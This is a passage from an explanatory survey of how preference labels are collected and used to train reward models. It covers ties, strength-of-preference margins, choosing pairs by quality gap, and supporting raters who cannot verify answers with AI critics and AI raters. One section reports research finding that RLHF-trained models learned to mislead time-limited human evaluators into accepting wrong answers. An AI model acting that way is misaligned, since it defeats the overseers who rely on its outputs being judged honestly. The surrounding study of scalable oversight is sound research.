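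Another common approach is to count a tie as half a vote for each answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this with the MultiPref data. If two raters call answer A slightly better, one calls B clearly better and one calls it a tie, A gets 2.5 votes and B gets 1.5, because slight and clear preferences count the same.

This treatment is closely related to the tie models. In Davidson's model, a tie affects training exactly as half a win for each answer would, and in the Rao–Kupper model, it has the effect of a whole win for each. In both models, a tie pulls the two scores together.

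*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) built both models into DPO and tested the new versions on translation and summarisation. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the trained models worse at these tasks, while adding them to the new versions did not. The new versions also kept the policy closer to its reference model. This makes sense because training on a tie pushes the quality gap implied by the policy's probabilities towards zero, and that gap is zero when the policy hasn't moved from the reference. Ties did no harm in the new versions, but the experiments don't show that they were worth collecting.

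A more recent experiment, in *RENEW* (2026), found little difference between discarding ties and counting them as half a vote each way. *RENEW* trains world models, which predict how an environment will change, on preferences between pairs of predictions. The comparison used 10,000 labels and five runs in each of three environments. In Sokoban, a box-pushing game, keeping the ties cut the error of a simple baseline from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised the error of RENEW itself from 0.078 to 0.085. Both changes were within the margin of error. Software supplied the preferences by comparing each prediction with the truth, so every tie was exact. Human ties are less reliable and may be worth even less.

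Ties may also be more useful between good outputs than between bad ones. *SoliReward* (2025), which trains reward models for generated video, uses ties only between good videos. It argues that a reward model trained only on winners and losers learns to push their scores as far apart as possible, which creates spikes in the scores that a video generator can exploit. Training on ties between good videos penalises these spikes. Two bad videos can be bad to different degrees, so treating them as equal would make the reward model worse at telling videos apart.

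### What a tie can mean

Raters may declare a tie for several reasons, and each calls for a different response from the developer.

| Why the rater declares a tie | What the developer could do |
|---|---|
| The answers are equally good | Train the reward model to score them equally |
| Each answer is better in a different way | Ask which is better on each point, or collect more votes to see how tastes divide |
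| Both answers are bad | Record that separately, because a comparison can't lower both scores |
| The rater didn't check, or couldn't | Discard the label or ask a better-qualified rater |

Llama 2's bottom category mixes most of these. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) separates some of them by letting raters choose A, B, "tie" or "both bad / cannot judge". Its raters could see a reference answer and had to judge correctness before length, fluency or formatting, so a tie meant that the answers were equally good on a stated standard. But the last option still combines pairs where both answers are bad with pairs the rater couldn't judge. A developer deciding whether to hire experts would need to separate them.

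Written instructions can't guarantee that raters report ties honestly, because calling a tie is the quickest way to finish a difficult comparison. A developer could test for this by adding pairs in which one answer contains a known error that takes effort to find. If raters often call these pairs ties, they probably aren't checking.

### How much a strength label can add

A strength scale adds more thresholds. A rater might call an answer slightly better when the perceived difference is above 0.5 and much better when it is above 2. The strength label contains the same noise as the choice, since both come from the same perceived difference. On a near tie with a gap of 0.2, this rater would call one answer "much better" 24% of the time, and 41% of those labels would go to the worse answer.

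This limits how far strength labels can help with near ties. A forced choice on a near tie provides 0.25 units of Fisher information about the gap. If raters follow the threshold model, adding a tie option used on 20% of equal pairs raises this to 0.29, and even an infinitely fine scale raises it only to 0.33. With that scale, a developer who needed 270 forced choices to settle a pair with a gap of 0.2 would still need about 200 labels. If raters instead follow Davidson's model, the same tie option lowers the information to 0.20.

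Recording strength of preference adds much more information on easy pairs. If raters pick the better answer 90% of the time, a forced choice provides 0.09 units of information, while a very fine scale could provide 0.33. Strength labels are therefore least useful on close pairs, where developers most need help.

### Margins and weights

Developers have two main ways to use strength labels when training a reward model. One is to require a larger score difference when the rater's preference is stronger. If the chosen answer currently scores d above the other, the training penalty becomes

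−log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − m))) )

where m is a margin that grows with the stated strength. The other way is to multiply the ordinary penalty by the strength:

−m · log( 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) )

The next table shows how strongly one label pushes the two scores apart, depending on the gap the model already predicts. The strongest label has a margin of 3 or a weight of 3.

| Label and treatment | Push when predicted gap is 0 | Push when predicted gap is 2 |
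|---|---|---|
| Ordinary choice | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Weakest preference, margin of 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Strongest preference, margin of 3 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Strongest preference, weight of 3 | 1.50 | 0.36 |
| Tie, half a vote each | 0 | −0.38 |

If a near tie is given a margin of 0, it has the same influence as it would have without a margin, so the rater's choice still pushes the two outputs' scores apart, even though it may be little better than a guess. Weighting comparisons by strength of preference reduces the relative influence of near ties, but only a tie label pulls the scores together.

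Touvron and colleagues tested two sets of margins on Llama 2's helpfulness data. The small margins ran from 0 for "negligibly better / unsure" to 1 for "significantly better", and the large ones from 0 to 3. The table shows how often the reward model picked the same answer as the rater.

| Rater's label | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
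| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

Accuracy falls by almost 25 points from the top category to the bottom, so the labels do identify the harder pairs. But the margins helped most on the pairs that were already easiest and made little difference on near ties. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the model. This is reasonable early in training, but Meta's own share of clearly different answers was falling from batch to batch.

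Margins also distort the scores. If raters prefer the better answer 90% of the time and always call their choice "significantly better", ordinary training settles on a score gap of 2.2, which matches the 90%. A margin of 1 stretches the gap to 3.1, and a margin of 3 stretches it to 5.1, which would imply over 99% agreement. Touvron and colleagues saw a related effect, in which larger margins split the reward model's scores more sharply into a high group and a low group. They warn that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes.

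Wang and colleagues compared margins with weights on the same data. They tested reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known answers, and looked separately at chat questions where the model has to pick a great answer over a good one. They also trained policies with matching versions of DPO and measured how often an automated judge preferred the policies' answers to a fixed reference, after correcting for length.

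| Treatment of strength | RewardBench score | Great against good chat answers | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 91.5 | 80.3 | 40.4% |
| Margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 41.1% |
| Weight | 92.7 | 83.5 | 41.0% |

Weighting worked best for the reward model, especially on the harder chat questions, although GPT-4 had supplied some of the correct answers there. It made almost no difference to the policies. Each win rate had a standard error of about 1.7 points, more than twice the gap between the highest and lowest. This comparison is therefore weak evidence that strength labels improve the finished model.

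With weights from 1 to 3, one "much better" vote also outweighs two "slightly better" votes for the other output. A developer might want this if the rater has spotted a serious error, but not if the rater simply uses strong words.

### When raters use the scale differently

Two raters can perceive the same difference and label it differently. Suppose one rater calls an answer "much better" when the perceived difference is above 1, and another does so when it is above 3. For a pair with a gap of 1, the first will call the better answer "much better" 50% of the time and the second 12% of the time. A margin or weight based on these labels treats them as if they meant the same thing.

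*ResponseRank* avoids this problem by comparing strengths only within a group, such as the labels from one rater. It ranks the pairs in each group from strongest preference to weakest, and trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the pairs ranked higher, so no one has to decide how large a difference "much better" stands for. If a group contains a single pair, the method becomes ordinary Bradley–Terry training, so a developer can mix pairs that have strength labels with pairs that don't.

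In tests with made-up items and simulated raters, the method measured strength of preference by response time. It matched a standard model trained on all the data while using 61% to 83% as much data. But the simulations assumed that response time depends on strength of preference, and one used the drift-diffusion model to generate both.

The results on real language data were less encouraging. The researchers tried three measures of preference strength on MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and tested the reward models on the benchmark RewardBench 2.

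- Agreement among the four raters improved the score by 3.0 points over ordinary training. It also allowed the reward model to match ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs.
- The strength that raters stated, either "slight" or "clear", improved the score by 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance.
- Response time performed poorly, perhaps because raters also had to fill in categories and justifications.

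Agreement between raters was the measure that worked best, but it was also the most expensive. A developer who normally buys one label per pair would need 2.8 times as many labels to train on 70% of the pairs with four labels each. Agreement is cheap to use only if the developer has already paid for several raters.

In the HelpSteer3 data, strong preferences predicted another rater's choice better than weak ones did. But stated strength doesn't seem reliable enough on its own to improve the reward model much.

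### Allowing for uncertain prompts

Raters may also be less consistent on some prompts than on others, much as Thurstone's judges were on ambiguous specimens. An even vote can therefore mean that the two outputs are close in quality or that the prompt is hard to judge.

Khorasani and colleagues try to separate the two by giving each prompt its own uncertainty, q. They take the gap implied by the policy's probabilities, subtract a margin based on the rater's stated strength, and divide the result by q:

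(implied gap − margin) / q

The result replaces the ordinary gap in the DPO formula. Near the margin, a label on a prompt with a large q affects the policy less.

To estimate q, they trained five preliminary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts. They then checked how well each policy's implied gaps matched the stated strengths on the prompts it hadn't seen. Because most prompts had only one pair of answers, too few to estimate q separately for each prompt, they trained a small network to predict q from features of the prompt and limited q to between 0.5 and 2.

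They tested the method on an eight-billion-parameter model with 800 new prompts. They used an automatic reward model to compare the answers with those from ordinary DPO.

| Method | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|
| Strength margins only | 54.8% |
| Margins and prompt uncertainty | 55.8% |
| Margins and length correction | 56.6% |
| Margins, prompt uncertainty and length correction | 65.3% |
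| SimPO (length correction, no strength labels) | 58.9% |

The length correction divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. The combined method did clearly best, but the strength labels alone did worse than SimPO, a method that ignores them. On a smaller, one-billion-parameter model, the strength labels alone won 50.6% of comparisons, no better than ordinary DPO.

Khorasani and colleagues trained each policy only once, and an automatic judge may not match people's preferences. They also warn that q could reflect errors in the preliminary policies instead of real uncertainty among raters. The experiment therefore supports scaling the margins but doesn't show that the method has found the prompts people disagree on.

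Another approach is to estimate disagreement before training. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked a language model to judge every training pair ten times and set the margin according to how lopsided the votes were. If k of n votes favour one answer, the margin is

m = |k − n/2| / (n/2)

A unanimous vote gives a margin of 1, a 7–3 split gives 0.4 and an even split gives 0. This is described as regularisation because it stops the reward model from learning equally large gaps for contested and uncontested pairs.

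To test the new margins, Padmakumar and colleagues had three people estimate how ten users would split on each of 150 pairs, then correlated these estimates with the reward model's predictions. On prompts with several acceptable answers, the new margins raised the correlation from 0.57 to 0.63, while on prompts with one correct answer it stayed at 0.80. The largest gain, from 0.25 to 0.38, came on subjective prompts from datasets that the model hadn't trained on, but that group had only 34 pairs. When the two answers were paraphrases of each other, the correlation rose only from 0.63 to 0.65.

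Simulated votes cost far less than ten human ones, but they may misjudge how much people disagree. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models agreed moderately with people about which answer was better, but only weakly about how much better it was. The models also tended to agree with one another more than people agreed with one another, so their votes could be nearly unanimous on a pair that divides people. A developer could check for this by buying several human labels for each pair in a small sample and comparing them with the simulated votes.

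## Building pairs with a deliberate quality gap

A rater can report a near tie only after reading both answers, and by then the developer has paid for the reading. It is cheaper to show raters fewer near ties, which a developer can do by choosing the answers more carefully, altering one of them, or changing the prompts.

### Choosing the answers

The simplest method is to take the two answers from different models, or from one model under different settings. If the quality of a model's answers varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, two answers from that model differ by 0.56 on average. If a second model is better by 1 on average and just as variable, a pair with one answer from each has an average gap of 1.05.

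The better answer now comes from the stronger model 92% of the time, so the policy can match most labels by copying that model's habits, whether or not those habits make answers better.

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much damage this can do. The study used DPO to train an eight-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers, one its own and one from another model. A larger language model scored each answer from 0 to 9, and the higher-scoring one became the preferred answer. The table gives the trained model's average score on three benchmarks.

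| Which answer won | Average score |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 16.9 |
| Sometimes the model's own, sometimes the other model's | 29.4 |
| Always the model's own | 23.4 |
| Always the other model's | 15.9 |

When the other models always won, training left the model slightly worse than before. He and colleagues suspect that it learned to recognise where an answer came from instead of what made it good. A developer can reduce this risk by pairing models that are good at different things, so that each wins on some prompts, but such models are harder to find as the leading ones become more alike.

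Another method uses a reward model to pick the pair. The policy generates, say, 16 answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the rater sees only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. With the same spread of 0.5, the average quality gap grows from 0.56 to about 1.8 if the scores match the answers' true quality, or to about 0.9 if their correlation with quality is only 0.5. If the scores are unrelated to quality, the gap stays at 0.56.

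The reward model's biases also affect which pairs it picks. If it overrates long answers, the rater will often see a very long answer beside a very short one, and the label may reflect length more than substance.

### Changing one of the answers

A rater who has chosen the better answer can also edit it to improve it. The developer then has three answers in a known order, with the edited version first and the rejected one last. If the original two were nearly tied, with a quality gap of 0.2, and the edit adds 1, the gap between the edited and rejected answers is 1.2. At that gap, 77% of raters would prefer the edited answer.

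An edit can also show the policy what to change, because the rest of the answer stays the same. But editing takes longer than choosing, and it requires a rater who can write something better. Ranking the edited version above the original also assumes that the edit was an improvement, which nobody checks unless the developer pays another person to compare the two.

The opposite approach is to make one answer worse on purpose. A developer can insert a false claim, remove a step from an argument, or tell a model to write a weaker version. The developer then knows in advance which answer is better, and can use the pair for training without a rater or to test whether raters notice the flaw.

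Artificial flaws may differ from the mistakes a strong policy makes on its own. They can also give unintended clues about which answer is meant to be better. In *JudgmentBench*, the answers written to be better were nearly always longer, so a reward model trained on such pairs could learn to favor length.

### Choosing the prompts

Harder prompts can widen the quality gap as long as the model sometimes succeeds, but they may also need longer answers. In Meta's comparisons for its Llama 3 models, the average coding answer was 463 tokens long, against 271 for general English. At four words a second, reading two coding answers takes nearly three minutes, while reading two general English answers takes about 1.7 minutes.

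A developer can also look for prompts on which two models behave differently. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) had pairs of models answer the same prompts and recorded the probability each model assigned to each token of its own answer. It then ranked the prompts from most to least different by comparing the two sets of probabilities, using KL divergence or cross-entropy. This requires no reward model and very little extra computing.

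Human annotators then compared the answers and could call both good or both bad, which counted as a tie. The table compares the number of ties in the top fifth of the ranking with the number in a random selection.

| Models compared | Ranked by KL divergence | Ranked by cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Two sizes of Flan-T5 | 55% fewer ties | 51% fewer ties |
| Two sizes of Dolly | 22% fewer ties | 7% fewer ties |
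| Flan-T5 and Dolly | 1% more ties | 10% fewer ties |

The method helped most when comparing two sizes of the same model, which is similar to a developer comparing two versions of a policy. But the result for Dolly was much weaker than for Flan-T5, and all the models were small by current standards, with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

Ranking the prompts also helped to identify the stronger model sooner. After 30% of the labels, the ratings put the right model ahead in both same-family comparisons when the prompts were ranked, but the wrong one when they were in random order. For Dolly this means little, because the final ratings were less than six Elo points apart.

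Selecting prompts this way can exaggerate the difference between models. In the earlier example, the new model does better on only a fifth of prompts, and testing on just that fifth would raise its measured win rate from 55% to 75%. Boubdir and colleagues warn that their method may over-represent pronounced differences, and recommend it for deciding what to label first, not for discarding prompts. If a developer used it to choose training data, the policy would also be trained on few labels from prompts where both models make the same mistake.

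For training, He and colleagues found almost the opposite. They had several models answer each prompt, then compared training on prompts where the answers' scores varied little with training on prompts where they varied a lot. The low-variance prompts produced better policies on every benchmark.

The two results can both be right because the studies measured different things. Boubdir and colleagues wanted to save people's time, while He and colleagues got their labels from a language model, which costs no more to run on a close pair than on an easy one. Low-variance prompts can also contain useful gaps. Five answers scoring 6, 8, 8, 8 and 9 have a variance of about 1, within He and colleagues' limit of 1.5, but the best and worst are three points apart.

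### How Meta combined these methods

Meta used several of these methods together for Llama 3, a family of open-weight models released in 2024. In each of six rounds of post-training, raters talked with the models and compared answers from two different models at every turn. Meta had trained these models on different mixtures of data, so their strengths differed. To collect better comparisons of code, it also trained a copy of the base model on about a trillion more tokens, mostly code.

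Raters marked the chosen answer as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". Meta then encouraged them to improve it, either by rewriting it or by giving the model feedback and asking it to try again. In conversations where the model used tools such as a search engine, raters could edit one of the answers if both had major problems, so that the model still had a good example to learn from.

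As the models improved, Meta made the prompts more complex, especially in areas where the models were still weak. For tool use, raters started with single requests, moved on to conversations, and finished with tasks that took several steps.

Meta trained the reward model and the policy only on pairs marked "significantly better" or "better" and discarded those in the bottom two categories. This removed many near ties from the training data, but raters had already spent time on them. If half of the pairs were discarded, each remaining label would cost twice as much. Some guesses would also remain in the data, because raters sometimes call one answer much better when the two are nearly equal.

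Meta also dropped the strength margins it had used for Llama 2, because they helped less as the amount of data grew. Meta changed so many things at once that it is impossible to tell from the finished models how much the filter or any other part of the pipeline contributed.

### When a wide gap stops being useful

Pairs with a wide quality gap need fewer labels to rank reliably, but the gap often comes from mistakes that a well-trained policy no longer makes. Take the earlier example of a prompt with three possible answers, worth 0, 1 and 2. It takes three labels to find out that the best answer beats the worst, where the gap is 2, and eleven to find out that it beats the middle one, where the gap is 1.

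The value of a comparison depends on how often the policy still gives the worse answer. The table shows how much the policy's average reward would rise, per label needed, if it replaced that answer with the best one.

| Strength of drift penalty | Gain per label, best against worst | Gain per label, best against middle |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.22 | 0.030 |
| β = 1 | 0.060 | 0.022 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
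| β = 0.25 | 0.0002 | 0.0016 |

Before training, a label on the wide gap is worth about seven times as much as one on the narrow gap. By the last row, the policy gives the worst answer only 0.03% of the time, and the ratio is roughly reversed. The developer should therefore start with wide gaps and move to narrower ones, even though each verdict then costs more. The example leaves out any effect a label has on the policy's answers to other prompts.

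He and colleagues tested gap size on real data by training policies on 30,000 pairs whose scores differed by one point, by two or three points, or by at least four. Policies trained on the two- or three-point gaps did best, averaging 1.3 points higher across the benchmarks than those trained on one-point gaps and 5.4 points higher than those trained on the widest gaps.

Pairs that were too easy therefore did more harm than pairs that were too close, but this may not hold for human labels. The language model scored each answer without randomness, so its label on a one-point gap was at least repeatable, while people often change their minds about close pairs. Noisier labels would make narrow gaps less useful and could make wider gaps better.

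The quality of both answers mattered more than the gap between them. He et al. compared pairs in which the winner scored at least 8 with pairs in which it scored 6 or less, keeping the gap sizes the same. The high-scoring pairs led to results 9.4 points better. When they introduced their rules one at a time, choosing moderate gaps improved results by 0.45 points, and choosing high-scoring answers improved them by another 1.36.

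For a developer who relies on people to label pairs, the best pairs for training are probably among the most expensive to label, because people tend to agree least about very good answers.

### Getting better answers from clearer prompts

One way to get two good answers is to improve the prompt. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) sampled several answers to each of 1,500 prompts and scored them with a reward model. The best answers scored higher for clear, complete prompts than for vague ones, and so did the worst answers.

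A very bad answer is of little use as the rejected one in a pair, because DPO soon trains the policy to avoid such answers, and the pair then barely changes it.

In Lee and colleagues' method, the policy first writes two answers to a prompt. If the reward model gives either a low score, GPT-4o criticises the prompt on seven points, such as clarity and completeness, and rewrites it. The policy then answers the new version, and the cycle repeats up to three times. Criticising and rewriting each prompt costs about $0.0026, roughly 1/300 of the $0.80 cost of a human comparison in the HREF study.

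An automated judge compared answers from an eight-billion-parameter model trained with DPO against a fixed reference. Corrected for length, the model's win rate was 11.9% with the original prompts and 18.8% with the rewritten ones. Discarding weak prompts instead of rewriting them lowered the win rate to 9.0%.

Part of the gain may have come from using one reward model both to find the weak prompts and to label the answers. When a different reward model labeled the answers, rewriting raised the win rate only from 11.7% to 13.9%. Rewriting can also change the task, although people judged that 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept the original purpose.

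Lee and colleagues also had three people judge a sample of 30 prompts and answer pairs. The reward model's label matched the majority's choice 71.4% of the time, with a margin of error of about 16 points. This doesn't show whether clearer prompts make comparisons easier for people. Clearer prompts might reduce disagreement about what a request means, but they could also improve the worst answers and so produce more near ties.

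### Taking account of what the policy knows

Two pairs can have the same gap in quality even though the policy has already learned one and not the other. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, therefore use two gaps. One is the difference between the reward model's scores. The other comes from the policy itself, which they calculate from the average log-probability that it gives to the tokens of each answer. They rank pairs by

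|reward model's gap| − |policy's gap|

A pair ranks highly if the reward model sees a clear winner and the policy barely distinguishes the answers.

Huang and colleagues used this score to select the top 40% of an existing dataset, about 24,000 pairs, and trained two small models on them. Training on the selected pairs instead of a random 40% raised the models' win rates by 2.5 and 6.2 points on one benchmark and by 4.7 and 7.1 on another. The combined score also did better than either gap alone.

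They also argue mathematically that, if the true rewards are known, always training on the pair whose gap is furthest from its target takes less than half as many steps as choosing pairs at random. This result applies to training time, not labelling, since the developer would need to know the rewards before choosing the pairs.

In *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a conflicting conclusion from theory alone. They argue that DPO converges faster on pairs where the reward gap and the policy's gap are both large and in the same direction. The table applies both rules to four pairs. A negative number means the policy favours the answer the reward model rejects.

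| Pair | Reward model's gap | Policy's gap | Huang and colleagues' score | Favoured by Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | No |
| Wide gap that the policy has learned | 4 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Wide gap that the policy hasn't learned | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | No |
| Reward model and policy disagree | 4 | −4 | 0 | No |

Much of the conflict arises because the two works examine different quantities. Huang and colleagues measured how good the policy was after training. Su and colleagues bounded the size of the gradient, the signal that determines how the policy changes. The gradient shrinks as the policy approaches its goal, but it also shrinks when the policy can learn nothing more from the training pairs, so fast convergence doesn't necessarily mean a better policy.

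The theorem also seems to contain a slip. It gives wide-gap pairs a sampling weight μ between 0 and 1, where 1 is random sampling, so it makes these pairs rarer. The conclusion that wide-gap pairs speed up training follows only if μ is above 1. Huang and colleagues' rule is the better guide for now, because they tested it on trained models.

None of these studies shows which quality gap is best for a policy trained on human labels, where a close pair takes more work to judge and yields a less reliable answer. A language model labelled the pairs for He and colleagues, and reward models did so for Huang and colleagues and for Lee and colleagues. Boubdir and colleagues used human raters, but only to compare finished models.

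### The judge that picks the pairs

Choosing pairs by their quality gap requires estimating the gap before raters compare the answers. A reward model can do this reliably only where it can already predict which answer raters will prefer, and in those areas new labels add little.

In an example from Huang and colleagues, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above a correct one, while the policy favoured the correct answer by 5.5. A selection rule that subtracted the policy's gap from the reward model's would give this pair a score of 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and prioritise it for training with the wrong label.

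Huang and colleagues avoid this by ignoring the direction of each gap, which lowers the score to 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. But the score would be the same if the reward model were right and the policy were confidently wrong. The rule would then skip a mistake that badly needs correcting.

A person could tell these two cases apart, so pairs on which the reward model and the policy strongly disagree are good candidates for human labels. Some should be easy to judge, since one answer may be wrong. The developer should also send raters some pairs chosen at random. If the reward model predicts the raters' choices well on the selected pairs but badly on the random ones, it is missing something people care about.

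Pairs made by editing or deliberately degrading an answer do not need a reward model, because the change determines which version should be better. But an editor can correct only the flaws they notice, and a developer can insert only the kinds of error they have thought of.

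## When the rater cannot check either answer

Choosing better pairs only works if somebody can tell which answer is better. With a long proof, a large program or advice on foreign law, there may be nobody on the rating team who can. The raters' votes then split evenly, just as they do when two answers are equally good.

### Equal answers and answers that only look equal

Suppose raters perceive only a share w of the quality gap Δ. The chance that a rater picks the better answer is then

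p = 1 / (1 + exp(−wΔ))

When w is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Raters guess when w is 0, and w is negative when the worse answer looks better to them. The developer's loss from a wrong label is the difference in quality between the two answers, Δ, so the average loss per label is Δ · (1 − p), where p is the probability that the label is correct.

| True gap | Raters can see it (w = 1) | Raters cannot see it (w = 0) |
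|---|---|---|
| Small (Δ = 0.2) | Right 55% of the time, average loss 0.09 | Right 50% of the time, average loss 0.10 |
| Large (Δ = 3) | Right 95% of the time, average loss 0.14 | Right 50% of the time, average loss 1.50 |

Raters who can't see the gap between two answers split their votes evenly whether the gap is small or large, but the loss from the large gap is fifteen times as great. With 271 votes per pair, the average loss from gaps that raters can see falls to about 0.01 or less, but adding equally skilled raters doesn't change the loss from gaps they can't see.

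Recording such a pair as a tie does no harm if the answers are equally good, but if one is much worse, the reward model learns to give a sound answer and a faulty one the same score.

Raters don't know which case they are looking at. Showing them the pair again doesn't help, since they guess both times. The developer needs a way to see more than the raters do. Jan Leike, who had worked on this problem at OpenAI, described several in a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A developer can observe the outcome, for example by running a program, or pay people with more expertise for better labels. But many tasks have no outcome to observe, and Leike expects that at some point there will be no better-qualified people to hire. He also suggested planting flaws in answers, though it is hard to make them look natural.

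### What raters miss

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people misjudge answers when time is short. The researchers gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a question about a long passage was correct. Ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run and test. The researchers checked the readers' judgments against those of other readers who had no time limit, and the students' judgments against about 34 tests for each programming problem. They compared the models' answers before and after reinforcement learning.

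| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, votes from Chatbot Arena | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The training hardly improved the answers, but raters approved them more often and missed more of the mistakes. Raters used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't trying less hard. In the worst case, their error rate was 58.5%, which is worse than a coin toss. If every question had that error rate, a majority of 25 raters would be right only 19% of the time.

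Some of these errors came from lack of time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take over 15 minutes to read at four words a second, so a developer could probably remove many of the errors by paying for five times as much reading time. The models were also small, at seven billion parameters, and error rates may be quite different for current models.

More time helps less when the rater lacks the knowledge to use it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a language model they knew was usually right. They scored 55% on their own and 71% after about seven minutes of conversation per question. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answer every time.

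Each person got one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong. Only 72 of the 192 people reached the right answer, and in 20 of those cases the model had changed its answer during the conversation. In a second study, participants researched a model's long answers online and became more confident in them even when they were wrong, so a rater who feels sure after looking things up may still have missed an error.

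Experienced people also miss errors in work they are paid to review. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's contractors reviewed code containing bugs that other contractors had inserted. The median reviewer had five years of Python experience, and the median review took about 50 minutes, yet the reviewers caught far fewer of the bugs than a language model did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliar code libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. At the $47 an hour that OpenAI assumed for GDPval's reviewers, a 50-minute review would cost about $39.

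### AI raters for the clear cases

A developer can let software judge the easy cases and have people judge the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* on 1,918 sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini models. Raters had to mark each sentence as accurate or not. The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgments that agreed.

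The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote on those sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest was right 89.3% of the time overall.

Accuracy improves only slightly, but people do much less work. At the speed people worked, collecting 5.5 ratings for every sentence would take about 420 hours. Collecting as many for only the 280 doubtful sentences would take about 105 hours, even at the slower pace Jain and colleagues recorded in a later round on harder sentences. Some of the work moves to the people who supply the trusted labels, because a developer needs those labels to find out how reliable the AI's confidence is.

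The method also depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. This is hardest to rely on for the strongest models' work, on which GDPval's automated grader did worse.

Majority voting among people working alone raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, so extra votes help when some errors are random. But five independent raters who are each right 75% of the time should produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that people tended to make mistakes on the same sentences, which voting can't correct.

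### Splitting the work of checking

A rater can judge the parts of an answer instead of the whole, or leave some of the steps to software. Jain and colleagues used an AI rater that broke each sentence into separate claims, searched for evidence, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They showed different parts of this work to different groups of people and compared the groups' accuracy on the doubtful sentences.

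The groups that saw only the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, against 69.3% for people without help, and no other kind of help significantly improved accuracy. When the AI's verdict was right, the quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and when it was wrong they did no harm (64.0% against 61.5%). People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

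In a further round, raters with quotations judged the doubtful sentences by majority vote, which raised the combined accuracy over the whole set from 89.3% to 91.3%. As the same pool of raters gained practice, their individual accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations then made no significant difference, and raters who saw the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence did worse than those without help.

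Checking the parts of two answers isn't enough to tell which is better. If raters judge each sentence correctly 91.3% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will judge every sentence of a ten-sentence answer correctly only 40% of the time. They can still pick the better answer despite some of these mistakes. But someone has to decide how much each error matters, and notice faults that no single sentence contains, such as a missing warning or a conclusion that doesn't follow.

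### Critiques written by a model

A model can also look for faults and leave the rater to confirm them. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to read a request and an answer and comment on possible problems, attaching each comment to a quotation from the answer. To create the training data, contractors planted subtle bugs in model-written code and described them. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bugs the critiques should mention.

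On code with natural mistakes, contractors preferred the critic's comments to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. People who worked with the critic wrote more comprehensive reviews than people working alone. They found about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but invented fewer. So in this test the people mostly helped by discarding false alarms.

OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic found a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, which probably had more faults to begin with. The critic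 was still useful for deciding which labels to check again.

Leike described a less encouraging experiment, which tested whether critiques make people's verdicts more accurate. Participants had to spot failing programs without running them. Those with the critic did better on average, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The time saved depends on how quickly a rater can confirm a suspected fault. CriticGPT made about four comments per answer. If each took five minutes to check, the rater would need 20 minutes instead of the 50 that an unaided review took. But the rater would learn nothing in that time about faults the critic missed. Some of the work shifts to planting bugs and dismissing ones the critic invented, which were still common. McAleese and colleagues also warn that critics could introduce their own consistent biases into the labels.

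### Debate between models

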